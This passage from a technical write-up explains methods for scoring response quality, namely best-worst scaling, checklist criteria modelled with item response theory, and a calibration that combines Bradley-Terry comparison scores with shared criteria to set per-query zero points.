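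Comparing responses with those of a fixed reference model does not give prompts a common zero point either. The reference model writes a different response to each prompt, and beating a poor response is easier than beating a good one. Wins on two prompts represent the same level of quality only if the reference responses are equally good.

### Best-worst scaling

In best-worst scaling, a rater sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. These two choices settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. Each item appears in several sets, and its score is

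(times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

An item shown eight times, chosen five times as best and once as worst, scores 0.5.

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale. Crowdworkers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were. When the same worker rated a term twice on the nine-point scale, the two ratings differed 37% of the time.

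To measure reliability, Kiritchenko and Mohammad repeatedly split each method's annotations into two halves and correlated the resulting ranks. With all the data, the correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many annotations. The gap was largest for difficult phrases, such as positive phrases containing a negation ("nothing wrong"), with correlations of 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. However, a best-worst annotation requires reading four terms and making two choices, so the reduction in work is smaller than the reduction in annotations.

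The scores are still relative. Every set adds one best and one worst choice, so if all items appear equally often, their scores average 0 however good or bad the items are. Removing the weakest items would lower the scores of the remaining ones, much as in the tests of synthetic voices. The other items in a set may also influence LLM judges. When Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 models rank three responses, replacing one response reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases.

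### Yes-or-no criteria

Unlike a ranking, a checklist gives information about absolute quality, because even the best available response can fail every criterion. But a checklist's total, like that of any rubric, depends on how hard the criteria are. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to apply five criteria to search results and estimated the difficulty and discrimination of each criterion. The last column of the table shows the chance that a document of quality 0 on the paper's scale passes each one.

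| Criterion | Difficulty | Discrimination | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the topic of the query | −2.57 | 1.17 | 95% |
| Contains useful information | −2.00 | 1.05 | 89% |
| Discusses the particular detail | −0.25 | 0.94 | 56% |
| Answers the question directly | 0.71 | 1.16 | 30% |
| Treats the topic in depth | 4.12 | 0.69 | 6% |

Checklists with few criteria also produce many ties. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* tries to break them by estimating quality from which criteria a response passed, not only how many. With equal discriminations, a curve based on the normal distribution separated 83% of tied pairs on medical questions and 39% on science questions, but the very similar logistic curve separated none. The extra distinctions therefore depend on the assumed shape of the curve, which is a weak reason to prefer one response over another.

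Direct comparison is a better source of fine distinctions, and shared criteria can supply the level that it lacks. Schmidt and colleagues combine the two. A judge first compares the documents found for each query, which gives each document a Bradley-Terry score t. The same judge then applies the five criteria to every document. The model for passing a criterion with discrimination a and difficulty b is

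P(pass) = σ(a × (τ × t + α − b))

The criteria have the same a and b for every query, but each query has its own α and τ. The offset α sets the zero point, which comparisons don't determine, and the positive factor τ sets the scale. Neither changes the order of the documents within a query. Because τ varied about threefold between queries, an offset alone would not have aligned the scores.

To test the result, 46 annotators graded documents without seeing the scores. The rank correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade was 0.54 before the calibration and 0.80 after it. The annotators answered similar questions, such as whether a document was useful and answered the query, and this similarity favors the method. The method also assumes that the judge applies each criterion equally strictly to every query. If the judge accepts a vague answer as direct on medical queries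 but not on legal ones, the calibration will place the medical documents too high.
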